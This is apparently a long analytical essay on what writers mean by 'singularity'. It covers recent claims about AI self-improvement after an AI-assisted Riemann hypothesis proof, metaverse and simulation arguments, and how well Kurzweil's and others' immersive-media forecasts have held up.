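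The writer Katherine Dee used the word even more loosely when she argued that the singularity had already happened, mentioning that she was typing on an iPhone while looking at 3D images of her unborn children. deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, replied that doctors first used ultrasound on fetuses in the 1950s. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 now, so most of the improvement came before digital technology. Similar figures for food and electricity support his case that daily life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. This evidence is a good answer to Dee, who also argued from daily life, but it can't rule out an intelligence explosion that has only just begun.

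Others use the word as an insult. Yudkowsky jokingly called this the "dreaded fourth meaning", in which somebody hears third-hand that some crazy nerds expect something huge and decides that it must be a religion. *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025) uses the language of religion, but Horgan also has an argument. When he debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, he said that science had made little headway against cancer or schizophrenia. This is an objection to the idea that everything accelerates together, but a much weaker one to the idea that machines could learn to design better machines.

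### After the Riemann hypothesis

The claims became bolder in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that several programs had checked every step by the next day. On the 22nd, Musk posted, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," as quoted in Stewartson's *Mathocalypse* (2026).

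This claim is at least definite. It matches the meaning on Sandberg's list that requires superhuman intelligence but not self-improvement. But proving the Riemann hypothesis shows superhuman ability only in mathematics, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that the same systems would struggle to plan a wedding. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, as saying that "Superintelligence is arriving", rather than that it has arrived. He said that forthcoming models could automate AI research.

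In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Yudkowsky treated the proof as a warning. Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that could go further. He expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI".

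Stewartson draws the opposite conclusion from a similar observation. He says that AI is good at proofs because a computer can check them without a human, and that no other human endeavour is like this. The second claim is too strong, since computers can also check whether a program runs faster or a chip design uses less power. The disagreement is about how far AI research can be checked automatically, as proofs can. A computer can easily check whether training code runs faster, but it can't easily check a decision about which line of research will matter in three years.

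In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop has already closed, because AI is producing new knowledge and some of it is helping to build better AI. One of his examples is a proof about multiplying matrices, the basic operation in modern AI. The proof lowers the exponent that describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, from about 2.37 to 2.25. All else being equal, that would cut the number of operations for matrices with 10,000 rows to about a third. But earlier records of this kind came from methods so complicated that they would save time only on matrices too big for any real computer. The theorem is a major achievement, but it may never speed up AI.

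A more cautious article, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), illustrates the problem with the word. It says we are "not yet in a post-human Singularity", since people still set the agenda and have to interpret the results. In the same sentence, it says "the threshold has clearly been crossed", without specifying which threshold.

The best evidence in these weeks came from the forecasters and supported the event horizon. In July they expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the proof came out they still expected it in about 2035. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Afterwards, bettors raised the odds of somebody settling P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50% within a week.

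These forecasts were badly wrong, but only about timing. Everybody knew what a proof would look like, and most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so they could recognise a proof even if it came nine years early. Vinge's wall, by contrast, was supposed to hide developments that people couldn't imagine.

### Emptied, or fairly revised?

The argument that the word is now empty is strongest when applied to statements that nothing could disprove. Altman writes in his essay that "wonders become routine", so ordinary life is what we should expect during a singularity, but extremely strange life would surely count too. The July podcast is worse than the essay in this respect, because readers could at least tell from the phrase "larval version" what was still missing. Marcus has a point when he says that none of these executives has defined the term, and they all have products to sell.

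But a gradual onset is a reasonable idea. Vinge allowed for a slow transition with a debatable beginning and end. The chain reaction also shows how the threshold of an intelligence explosion could pass unnoticed. Suppose the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to rises over several years from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1.1. At 0.5, AI doubles the effect of each improvement that people make, which would be enough to explain a pace like the one METR estimated at Anthropic. At 1.1, a single improvement leads to only about 2.6 in the tenth round. Nobody would notice a sudden change as the number passed 1, and researchers might need years of records to show that it had.

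So Altman could be right about how the singularity feels and still have announced it too early. Even if the approach is slow, AI would still have to cross a threshold, from multiplying human research to improving after the people stop. The evidence so far fits the claim that we are in the "foothills" of the singularity much better than the claim that we are "in" it.

A gradual version of the historical boundary needs a different test. Thorstad describes the singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity" in history, after which people's future depends mostly on their dealings with AI. A discontinuity is hard to reconcile with a gentle singularity, but the dependence could grow a little every year. Anyone who thinks people already depend on AI to that degree could make a claim worth debating, without using the word "singularity", by naming the decisions that people can no longer take back from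 AI.

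## What is being claimed when immersive media are called a singularity?

Some writers on virtual reality and the metaverse use "singularity" to mean AI that overtakes people. Others use it for the merging of many technologies into one virtual world, or for a simulation that nobody can tell from reality. The merger and the simulation could both happen without machines designing better machines, so progress towards them would be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

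In *Singularity Is Fast Approaching, and It Will Happen First in the Metaverse*, Kablan starts from the AI meaning of the word. He points out that human-like robots are hard to build, whereas an AI agent in a virtual world needs no body, so he expects agents to copy themselves, learn and take over there first. But software doesn't need a body outside virtual worlds either: the AI agents of December 2026 write programs and run experiments on ordinary computers, and a three-dimensional virtual city would add little to that work.

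### A word in a subtitle

*All One Needs to Know about Metaverse* (Lee, Braud and colleagues, 2021) has the subtitle "A Complete Survey on Technological Singularity, Virtual Ecosystem, and Research Agenda". Yet the word "singularity" doesn't appear in the abstract and appears only once in the introduction, in a sentence about identifying "the fundamentals of the metaverse and its technological singularity". No definition follows. The journal version (Lee, Braud and colleagues, 2024) keeps the subtitle, and its new abstract doesn't use the word either.

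The survey covers technologies, then the "ecosystem" of users and businesses, then a research agenda, in the same order as its subtitle. "Technological singularity" therefore seems to mean the coming together of the eight technologies expected to produce the metaverse: extended reality (virtual reality, augmented reality and mixtures of the two), user interaction, AI, blockchain, computer vision, robots and connected devices, edge and cloud computing, and future mobile networks.

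They expect the metaverse to develop in three stages:

1. Digital twins are detailed virtual copies of physical things, such as a building or a factory. Data from the originals keep the copies up to date.
2. Digital natives are people who, through their avatars, make new things inside the virtual worlds, some of which exist nowhere else. The worlds acquire their own economies, laws and customs. At first they are largely cut off from one another, but they gradually connect.
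3. Physical and virtual reality finally merge into what the survey calls "surreality". The virtual world now persists by itself and works together with the physical one. In one example, a man called Paul invites friends to his house, where they appear as avatars, while in their virtual meeting room they see him through a kind of window.

By this standard the metaverse had not arrived in 2021. Users had been building the virtual world Second Life for 18 years, but players still couldn't carry things from one game to another, and virtual meeting rooms vanished when the meeting ended.

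Only the third stage sounds at all like a singularity, but it is a merger of places and doesn't require anything to speed up. *A Survey on Metaverse* (2022) describes the same stages and adds that the virtual world will eventually be larger in scope than the real one. Size alone would not be a break with the past, because novelists have been inventing countries for centuries.

The history that Lee and colleagues tell also counts against runaway progress. Virtual worlds went from text games to open worlds, then to massively multiplayer games, and then to phones and headsets. Each change came when a new technology, such as the Internet or 3D graphics, became available, so virtual worlds have mostly used progress made elsewhere. The main exception is the graphics chip, which gamers paid for and AI researchers later adopted. The technologies have converged without runaway progress, and calling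 this a "technological singularity" adds nothing to the list of eight technologies.

### Does enough quantity become quality?

Di Pietro and Cresci (2022), in *Metaverse*, do define the word, and they argue that the metaverse is where the singularity will take place. Most of their paper concerns security and privacy, but its discussion contains an argument in four steps:

1. A singularity is a point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible, and changes civilisation in unforeseeable ways.
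2. This is almost equivalent to an idea of the German philosopher Hegel, that gradual changes in quantity eventually produce a change in quality.
3. The metaverse will bring technologies, platforms and sensors together in a single domain and generate enormous amounts of data, so it is the best candidate for such a change.
4. The result will be more than the sum of its parts, so researchers who study only the parts and their interactions will probably get wrong or incomplete answers.

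The second step is the weakest. Even if the metaverse does change in quality, it doesn't follow that the change will be uncontrollable, irreversible or unforeseeable, which are the alarming features in the first definition. In Hegel's best-known example, water stays liquid as it cools degree by degree and then turns to ice, but people can control freezing, reverse it and predict it very accurately.

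Water also freezes at a known temperature, whereas Di Pietro and Cresci don't specify what has to accumulate in the metaverse, or how much of it, so nobody could check whether the change has happened. They conclude that the metaverse is coming true "because we are at the beginning of the singularity", then put this more simply as "the time is ripe", which a company could say about any new product.

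The fourth step has more merit. If a virtual world connects 10 applications, they form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. With 100 applications there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many for anyone to test. An application that records eye movements to sharpen the picture may be harmless until somebody combines it with one that sells medicines. Di Pietro and Cresci expect metaverse platforms to track users' bodies, physiological responses and perhaps brainwaves, so they have good reason to expect nasty surprises. But the number of combinations rises smoothly, and the system does not become a different kind of thing at any particular size. Freezing is also a poor example of a whole that cannot be understood by analysing its parts, since physicists explain it through the forces between water molecules.

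The argument also depends on there being something close to a single metaverse. Di Pietro and Cresci expect at most a handful of giant metaverses to replace today's many Web platforms, forcing people with opposed views to share the same space. If companies keep their virtual worlds separate, the technologies never come together in one domain and the third step fails.

In a footnote, they suggest that von Neumann probably knew Hegel's idea and used "singularity" to restate it without naming Hegel, because naming him would have been unwelcome in the McCarthy years. They give no evidence for this. Ulam doesn't mention Hegel in his account of the conversation, the word may be Ulam's own, and von Neumann was a fierce anti-communist.

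Their practical advice is better than the argument for it. They want philosophers, lawyers and psychologists to study the metaverse alongside engineers now, while people can still influence how it develops. That makes sense for any powerful new medium. But the advice assumes that a wide enough range of experts could foresee the consequences, which is hard to reconcile with calling the metaverse a singularity, if a singularity's consequences are unforeseeable.

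### Worlds that pass for real

Other writers place the singularity at the point where people can no longer tell a simulation from reality. In *What if the tech singularity is a reality explosion?*, Björn calls this experience "merged reality". He studies consumers for Ericsson, which sells 5G networks and had used the phrase before. Ericsson's *Consumers expect AR and VR to merge with reality* (2017) forecast a drastic effect on people's lives and named 5G as a key technology.

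Björn's "reality explosion" is a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, because "reality can be anything imaginable". He then rephrases it as people being unable to tell a physical item from a digital one, which is a separate claim. He imagines a city centre where some buildings are digital and nobody knows or cares which. People there could still predict that a digital roof won't keep the rain off, and they would probably care which buildings were digital when they needed shelter.

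Björn's evidence concerns realism. More than seven in ten respondents to an Ericsson survey expected virtual game worlds to look indistinguishable from physical reality by 2030, and after more than 2,000 hours in virtual reality he was inclined to agree. Yet Boneworks, a game that combined all the advances he had seen, made him sick. He blamed the way it constantly pushed back against his movements, and concluded that better screens and gloves would not be enough without devices to handle muscle impulses and nerve signals. He wonders whether brain interfaces, 5G and several other technologies might combine in a "runaway combinatorial effect", but he doesn't explain how the combination would make the next improvement come sooner. He also finds it hard to believe that his digital city will exist by 2030.

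The video-game entrepreneur Rizwan Virk calls a similar threshold the "simulation point" and describes it as "a kind of technological singularity". Virk (2025), in *Is reality just a simulation?*, defines it as the point at which people can create virtual worlds indistinguishable from physical reality, with AI beings indistinguishable from biological ones. His interest began with virtual table tennis. In Scientific American's *The Metaverse Is Coming*, he recalls that he tried to lean on the table after a game and almost fell over.

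Virk, building on an argument by Nick Bostrom, thinks that if we can reach the simulation point, we are probably in a simulation already. If some civilisations create simulated worlds full of minds like ours, there could soon be billions of these worlds for every physical one. Simulated minds would then outnumber biological ones, so anybody who couldn't tell which they were should think they are probably simulated. Virk puts the probability at about 70%.

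Virk gets that number by describing ten stages of technology on the road to the simulation point, estimating that we are more than two-thirds of the way along, and inferring that we are at least 67% likely to be able to reach it. But the share of the road covered isn't the probability of reaching the end, and the hardest stages may well come last. According to RNZ (2022), they include downloading a person's consciousness into a computer, and Virk then thought the simulation point was 100 or 200 years away.

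The argument makes two more assumptions. The first is that civilisations able to run such simulations would choose to. Bostrom lists their choosing not to as a separate possibility, while Virk merges it with the impossibility of building them. The second is that the simulated people would have experiences. AI characters that only seem alive from the outside would satisfy Virk's definition, but a conscious reader could not be one of them. If simulations are 70% likely to be possible, and each of these two assumptions has a 50% chance of being true, the probability drops to about 18%.

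Whatever the right figure is, it concerns our present situation. If we live in a simulation, we always have, and reaching the simulation point would give us evidence of this but might not change the course of history. The AI beings in Virk's definition might change history a great deal, but they could do so just as well without a realistic simulated world.

"Indistinguishable from reality" can also mean either that a simulation fools the senses or that it behaves as reality does. In Vice's *Simulated Worlds Will Soon Be Indistinguishable From Reality*, the simulation engineer Andy Fawkes thinks machines will soon be able to fool the human senses, but he is much less sure that they will ever match how reality behaves, and gives the weather as an example. A headset can show a convincing storm on a day when no storm is coming. A simulation accurate enough to forecast the weather far ahead would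 make the future more predictable, which is the opposite of what Vinge expected from the Singularity.

The article calls the threshold a "simulation singularity", by analogy with the AI singularity, and the phrase has spread. Ecstadelic's *Nearing the Simulation Singularity* prefers it to Virk's "simulation point". TİHEK's *The Metaverse*, a Turkish official publication on human rights, uses both "simulation singularity" and "technological singularity", by which it means the point at which human intelligence outgrows its physical limits. Keeping two names for the two events is sensible because, as the Buddhist magazine Tricycle points out, the idea that we are living in a simulation is quite different from the idea that a singularity is near.

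### One generated city, several answers

One example shows how far apart the meanings are. On 27 October 2026, Google DeepMind released a preview of Genie 4, a world model, which is an AI system that predicts how a scene will change as someone acts in it. *Genie 4* describes photorealistic worlds that people make from text or images and explore in real time. People can also change the weather or add a character while the world is running.

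A scene in Genie 4 stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. After that, details can drift. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who turns a corner in a castle, comes back and finds an extra tower. If a world had a 99% chance of staying consistent through each two minutes, it would have a 74% chance of staying consistent for an hour and less than a 0.1% chance of doing so for a day. A persistent world would probably need to store where its objects are instead of predicting them again.

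Suppose engineers solve this, and AI generates a city that persists when everyone leaves and that thousands of people can visit at once.

The city might help to build better AI. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* quotes Google DeepMind as calling world simulation "a crucial aspect of building AGI". In one experiment, a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that a robot could rehearse before trying them for real. Agents could practise in the city for years without breaking anything, but they would also learn its mistakes. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, which worked because its simulated chess had exactly the rules of real chess. A generated city has only a model's approximation of the world's rules. An intelligence explosion would also require the agents to design better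 AI, which is a different skill from walking around a city or folding laundry. Human visitors and the headset would hardly matter to this loop.

The convergence question is much easier. A persistent city would clearly be a case of convergence, even if it never sped anything up. Genie 4 already joins models for images, sound and reasoning, and the city would add headsets, fast networks and a lot of storage. It would also make some older technologies unnecessary, because one model can do work that used to require separate software for graphics, physics and animation.

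Somebody who believes in accelerating change would ask how fast the limit is rising. It went from one minute to two in about 14 months. At that pace, reaching a whole day would take nine or ten more doublings, or about 11 years. But two data points are a very poor basis for a forecast, and a switch to stored worlds could remove the limit at once.

Whether the city would be a historical boundary depends on how people lived in it. Spending evenings there would be fairly familiar, since readers and gamers have long spent hours in invented worlds. It would be a bigger change if people also earned their living, kept their savings and settled their disputes there, because they would then lose nearly everything by leaving. The company that ran the city could rewrite its laws of nature overnight, which no government can do. Even so, the residents might be easier to predict than people outside, because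 the company could record everything they did.

| How the city is used | Better AI? | Convergence? | Historical boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents train there and nobody visits | Yes, with a runaway possible if they then design AI | Yes | Only through what the agents do later |
| Millions of people visit in the evenings | Hardly, apart from supplying data | Yes | No |
| People move their work and savings there and cannot easily leave | Hardly | Yes | Possibly |
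| Researchers solve problems there that they could not solve outside | Possibly, if they work on AI | Yes | Possibly, if they become superhuman |

### Interfaces that make people more capable

The research in the last row provides the strongest link between immersive media and the singularity. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence included interfaces that amplified their users' intelligence.

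Björn gives a small example of what this might involve. He had played table tennis seriously as a teenager but hadn't held a physical bat for 35 years when he entered a tournament in Japan. He came second and credited the hours he had played in virtual reality. This is one man's story, and he was relearning an old skill, but it suggests that a simulation can improve what people do outside it.

Jaron Lanier, who founded the early virtual-reality company VPL, has a more ambitious idea. One of the many definitions of virtual reality in his memoir, *Dawn of the New Everything*, is "instrumentation to explore motor-cortex intelligence". The motor cortex is the part of the brain that controls movement. A table-tennis player judges spin and speed far faster than anyone could work them out on paper. If a headset could turn a chemistry problem into something people could solve with their hands, they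 might apply that quick judgment to questions they now have to reason through slowly.

The interface is also what the technology most lacks. In Digital Trends, Virk argues that engineers need better ways to immerse people and record their responses, and that image sharpness is not the main obstacle to a fully convincing world. To amplify intelligence, the interface would also have to carry something that helps its user think. A brain implant that delivered the smell of the sea would make a virtual beach more convincing without making its user more intelligent.

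Amplification could in principle become a runaway process too, but only if each generation of headsets raised headset designers' productivity by more than the next generation added to their work. Nobody has shown that headsets make their designers even 10% more productive.

### Lanier's objection

Lanier wants virtual reality to extend what people can do, but he has argued against singularity thinking for more than 25 years. He compares it to the Rapture, the belief of some American evangelicals that God will suddenly take the virtuous to heaven before the end of the world. Kim and Kim make a similar comparison in their virtual reality artwork *The Hall of Singularity* (2024). Visitors swim through a cosmic temple and put a question about the future to the "Medium" of an AI deity. ChatGPT writes a prophecy, and another model turns it into a 30-second video. During the two minutes or so this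 takes, a veil hides the Medium and visitors can watch other people's prophecies. The title refers to the AI singularity, which Kim and Kim call "quasi-religious", and virtual reality is only the setting. They made the work as a metaphor for the way people mythologise AI, and the veil suits the metaphor well because it makes a processing delay seem sacred.

In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an excerpt from his first book, Lanier recalls a version of the Singularity that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used to tell at dinner in the early 1980s. Robots build slightly better robots, faster and faster, until they suddenly rule the Earth. In other versions people then live forever in virtual reality, inside a global brain big enough to hold everyone. Lanier mainly worries that people who expect the Singularity soon "might cease to design technology to serve humans", just as people who expect the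 Rapture soon may neglect the problems of this life.

This is a warning about how believers behave, and it could be right even if the Singularity is coming. But Lanier also claims that the living could never verify a Singularity, because it would involve people dying and being uploaded, or being wiped out in an instant. That applies at most to Minsky's ending. If machines began to improve themselves while people were still alive, people could measure the improvement, as METR has been trying to do at Anthropic.

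His technical objection looks much weaker now than it did in 2000. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, argued that software was not improving along with hardware. Indexing his files had taken about an hour ten years earlier, but it took all night on a much faster laptop. He said that people had shown "absolutely no evidence" that they could write software capable of starting a runaway, and predicted that keeping bad software working would eventually turn the Earth into "a planet of helpdesks". In 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. They achieved this largely by training neural networks on examples, an approach Lanier doubted would overcome the problem.

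The same essay's argument about the Turing test has lasted much better. Lanier pointed out that a computer can pass the test because it has become more intelligent or because the judge has become less so. He thought people were already lowering themselves in this way, for example by borrowing money they didn't need to improve the credit ratings that simple programs calculated for them. The simulation point has the same flaw. A virtual world could become indistinguishable from reality because engineers improved it or because its users had spent so long in it that they no longer noticed what was missing, and testing only whether people can tell the difference would produce the same result in both cases.

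Ray Kurzweil, one of the essay's main targets, agreed with at least one of its objections. In his reply, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he sides with Lanier against people who think that subjective experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter. The concession is significant because Lanier is a pioneer of virtual reality, a medium that consists of little except experience.

More recently, Lanier has questioned whether there is any new being to worship. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports his view that a language model is best understood as a huge collaboration among people, like Wikipedia, except that most of them never volunteered and few get any credit. Treating AI this way could change who gets paid for it and who takes the blame when it goes wrong. It does less to rule out an intelligence explosion, because a system made from human work could still design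 a better one.

Lanier does not reject AI-generated worlds either. A paper listed on his website found that creating virtual worlds from prompts can speed up editing from inside virtual reality and become part of the game. He would rather people used AI as a tool, and he objects to treating it as their successor. Vinge hoped for many of the same tools, but he thought that if they worked well enough, their users would no longer be human in the ordinary sense.

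## Have immersive media developed as the forecasts said?

Immersive media have mostly not developed as forecast. Kurzweil expected people to have virtual reality in their glasses and contact lenses by 2009 and to hold most of their meetings in it by 2019. As of December 2026, a computer can generate a photorealistic scene from a sentence, but most people do not own a headset to view it in virtual reality.

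### Kurzweil's glasses, body suits and nanobots

In July 2000 Kurzweil told SIGGRAPH, the main computer-graphics conference, that in the twenty-first century people would spend most of their time in virtual reality. *Merging Human and Machine* (Kurzweil, 2000) gives the same dates as *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. By 2009, glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina, and people could enter virtual environments on the Web at any time. Simulated touch would still be at an early stage.

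Kurzweil (2001) was just as definite in the talk itself, *The Human Machine Merger*. He said that going to a website would mean entering a virtual place, perhaps with a few thousand friends and in a different body. He also expected that by 2009 experimental suits would give the whole body a sense of touch.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would communicate with one another and with computers mainly through displays in glasses and lenses. He also predicted that realistic touch would let people "do virtually anything with anybody, regardless of physical proximity". indi.ca's *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* points out that he based many of his other forecasts for 2019 on these displays, so his mistake about them made many of those forecasts wrong too.

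Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. They unanimously marked five as false, and all five concerned immersive media. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and another was that a fully convincing environment for touch would be widely available.

Kurzweil (2006) also moved the date for the glasses, to the early 2010s. He expected that by then it would be "fairly routine" for a speaker to appear in three dimensions somewhere else. He was already giving about a third of his talks that way, using a system called Teleportec.

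Kurzweil's boldest forecast was that in about 2030, robots no bigger than blood cells, which he calls nanobots, would sit in the brain's capillaries beside the nerve fibres that come from the senses. They would do nothing until a person wanted virtual reality, and would then block the real signals and replace them with signals from a virtual world. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he says this would cover all the senses and the emotions too, but he considers it more important that the nanobots' connection to the brain would expand human intelligence.

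The date follows fairly directly from Kurzweil's estimate that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. The small wireless sensors called Smart Dust were then a millimetre across, and a red blood cell is about 0.008 millimetres across. Shrinking the sensors to that size, a factor of 125, would take 28 years at his rate. But in December 2025, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan announced some of the smallest programmable robots yet, which measured about 0.2 by 0.3 millimetres. At Kurzweil's rate, they should have been about 0.014 millimetres long. Even robots that small would need power, a wireless link and some way to stay in the brain without causing a stroke.

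### The Metaverse Roadmap

The Acceleration Studies Foundation, which organised the 2005 conference on accelerating change where Vinge spoke, tried a more collective approach. With a budget of about $100,000, it held a summit of invited experts, ran surveys and published the results in June 2007.

Smart, Cascio and colleagues, in *Metaverse Roadmap*, define the metaverse as the convergence of "virtually-enhanced physical reality" and "physically persistent virtual space". They did not expect a single unified metaverse. Instead they drew two axes. One runs from technologies that add to the real world to those that simulate another. The other runs from technologies about the user's identity to those about the surrounding world. This gives four scenarios:

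| | About the user | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds to reality** | Lifelogging: people record their own lives | Augmented reality: information overlays the surroundings |
| **Simulates reality** | Virtual worlds: people act through avatars | Mirror worlds: digital models copy real places |

In the *Metaverse Roadmap Report*, Cascio (2007) stresses that these are four perspectives, not separate worlds. The scheme has held up well as a guide to what people would build. Online maps with street-level photographs are mirror worlds that billions of people use. Phones and watches log their owners' steps, sleep and photographs. More than 100 million people a day visit Roblox, a platform of virtual worlds, though most of them are young and use an ordinary screen. Augmented reality has been the slowest of the four to develop.

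The numerical forecasts were much less accurate. The foundation asked what share of internet users in developed countries would use a 3D avatar at least once a week in 2016 for something other than games and entertainment. The summit's experts said 50% and visitors to the website said 52%. About a billion people in those countries were online by 2016, so the forecast meant around 500 million users. Second Life, the best-known world of this kind, had about one million users a month. The forecast was far too high, even though Smart and colleagues described the expected adoption as "limited".

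They were more perceptive about the important topics that they said their scenarios barely covered: internet television, videoconferencing and conversational interfaces. They thought conversational interfaces might become a key driver only between 2016 and 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT within that period, in November 2022. All three technologies work without a headset and have become part of ordinary life for far more people than virtual reality has.

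### Vinge's invented worlds

Vinge's stories show what a singularity writer thought immersive worlds might be for, though it would be unfair to judge them as forecasts because they are fiction. In *True Names* (1981), hackers enter a shared world called the Other Plane through electrodes on their heads. The link carries less data than a television picture, and the users' imaginations fill in the rest. Two of them eventually become superhuman for a while because they control so much of the world's computing power, and the scenery of the Other Plane has little to do with it.

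*Rainbows End* (2006) takes place in San Diego in 2025. People wear computers in their clothes and contact lenses that lay shared images over the streets, and an elderly poet recovering from Alzheimer's disease has to go back to school to learn how to use them. In the real 2025, phones could recognise a street and draw on a picture of it, and mobile networks were fast enough to share the result, but nobody could buy the contact lenses. Mojo Vision came closest. Its chief executive wore a prototype in June 2022, but the company stopped developing it about six months later.

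### What 624 experts expected of 2040

In February 2022, four months after Facebook renamed itself Meta, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether the metaverse would be a "truly fully-immersive, well-functioning aspect of daily life" for at least half a billion people by 2040. According to Elon University's *The Future of the Metaverse* (2022), 54% of the 624 respondents said yes and 46% said no.

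The difference is about 50 people, and the sample was not random, so the result shows little more than that these experts disagreed. It doesn't mean they gave the metaverse a 54% chance.

Some forecasters may also have disagreed about what "metaverse" means rather than about what would happen. Jon Radoff, who runs a metaverse consultancy, counted popular games and social spaces as part of the metaverse, so he said it was already important to several billion people. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania expected virtual worlds to grow in importance but said that 500 million people would not be living in "the metaverse" in any more meaningful way in 2040 than in 2022.

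In Pew Research Center's *The Metaverse in 2040*, a notable share of the experts expected augmented and mixed reality to matter more than full immersion. Alf Rehn of the University of Southern Denmark predicted a "relatively mundane experience" in which people use glasses to check a message or a menu. That description already fits the more advanced smart glasses quite well. Mike Liebhold, who had attended the Roadmap's summit, expected low-cost mixed-reality contact lenses by 2040, about thirty years after the date Kurzweil first gave for such lenses.

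### What people were buying

Consumer virtual reality hardly existed in 2009. The first widely sold headset of the current generation, the Oculus Rift, came out in 2016. Meta, which owns Oculus, had sold about 20 million of its Quest headsets by early 2023, while phone makers sell more than a billion smartphones a year. Headset shipments fell in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Meta has spent more than anyone else testing demand for immersive media. When Mark Zuckerberg renamed the company in October 2021, he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. A year later, Meta's own virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 users a month. Its headset and glasses division lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's jobs, closed several virtual-reality game studios and shifted money towards glasses.

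Glasses are selling much better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, up from about two million in 2023 and 2024 combined. Most of these have a camera, speakers and an AI assistant but no display, so people are now buying wearable computers, but mainly to talk to them. Meta's first consumer pair with a display, released in September 2025, shows one eye a small image that covers about 20 degrees of the wearer's roughly 200-degree field of view.

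Recent reviews are similarly restrained. *A multidisciplinary approach to understanding the technology, opportunities, challenges, and implications* (2025) concludes that there is "still no true example of a metaverse", only early ones. Its definition requires a metaverse to persist over time and let people move between different companies' systems, as they do between websites. *Is the metaverse really coming to fruition?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds benefits in education, training and medicine, including cheaper and safer training, but also weak hardware, discomfort and health risks.

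| Forecast | Due | Verdict in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or contact lenses provide full visual immersion | 2009 | Wrong, and still missing | Immersion requires a bulky headset |
| Displays in glasses are the main way to communicate | 2019 | Wrong | People use phones |
| Most meetings take place in virtual reality | 2019 | Wrong | Remote meetings use flat video |
| Realistic touch at a distance | 2019 | Wrong | Consumer controllers mostly just vibrate |
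| Blind people routinely use reading glasses with a computer | 2019 | Late, partly right | Smart glasses can read text and describe a scene aloud |
| People begin to have relationships with virtual personalities | 2019 | Right | Companion chatbots were available by 2017, mostly as text |
| Half of internet users in rich countries use avatars weekly outside games | 2016 | Wrong | Second Life had about a million users |
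| Nanobots provide immersion for all the senses | About 2030 | Not yet due, very unlikely | No such device exists |
| Half a billion people use an immersive metaverse daily | 2040 | Not yet due | Headset sales have fallen |

### Why the pictures improved faster than the headsets

The Rift of 2016 needed a cable to a powerful desktop computer. The Quest 3 of 2023 has a built-in computer and cost less than the Rift alone. Its image is about twice as sharp, at 25 pixels per degree of view instead of about 13. The human eye can distinguish around 60, which ordinary headsets would match in the early 2030s if they kept improving at the same pace. In 2019 the Finnish company Varjo was already selling a headset for about $6,000 that came close to this in the centre of the view. Kurzweil's forecast for sharpness was therefore too early, but not hopelessly wrong.

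Headsets became much more capable over seven years but no lighter. The Quest 3 weighs about 515 grams, compared with around 30 grams for a normal pair of glasses.

Optics are a large part of the problem. Transistors improved for decades by shrinking, but a lens has to stay big enough to fill the wearer's view. The eye can't focus on a screen a few centimetres away, so the headset has to bend the light to make the screen seem further away. In most headsets that apparent distance is fixed, so when a virtual object comes close, the eyes turn inwards to look at it but still have to focus further away, which tires many people.

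Nausea has a similar cause. Faster chips have helped a lot by reducing the delay between a head movement and the change in the picture. But when a seated person runs through a virtual forest, they see movement that their inner ears don't sense, and a faster chip can't change that.

Touch is harder still. A glove can vibrate when its wearer reaches a virtual table, but it can't hold them up if they lean on the table. That requires a device that pushes back and is fixed to the floor or to another part of the body.

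Kurzweil's nanobots would avoid all of these problems by sending signals straight to the nerves. Surgeons have done something like this for decades with cochlear implants, which let many deaf people hear using about twenty electrodes. Sight is much harder. A retinal implant that restored some reading vision in a trial published in 2025 has 378 pixels, whereas the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The number of pixels would have to double between 11 and 12 times to match that. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. Stimulating nerves is a different task, but at that pace 11 doublings would take 77 years, which is far too slow for Kurzweil's forecast.

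Generated worlds are the opposite case, because a faster or cleverer computer helps directly. Genie 3, the Google DeepMind world model that preceded Genie 4, drew about 22 million pixels a second in 2025. Filling both screens of a Quest 3 at 90 frames a second takes about 820 million, which is 37 times as many but only a little more than five doublings. Headsets can also save work by drawing less detail where the eye isn't looking. Kurzweil expected computer graphics to make up more than half of the computer field by 2030, since somebody would have to create all the virtual worlds. He seems to have underestimated how much of that work AI could do.

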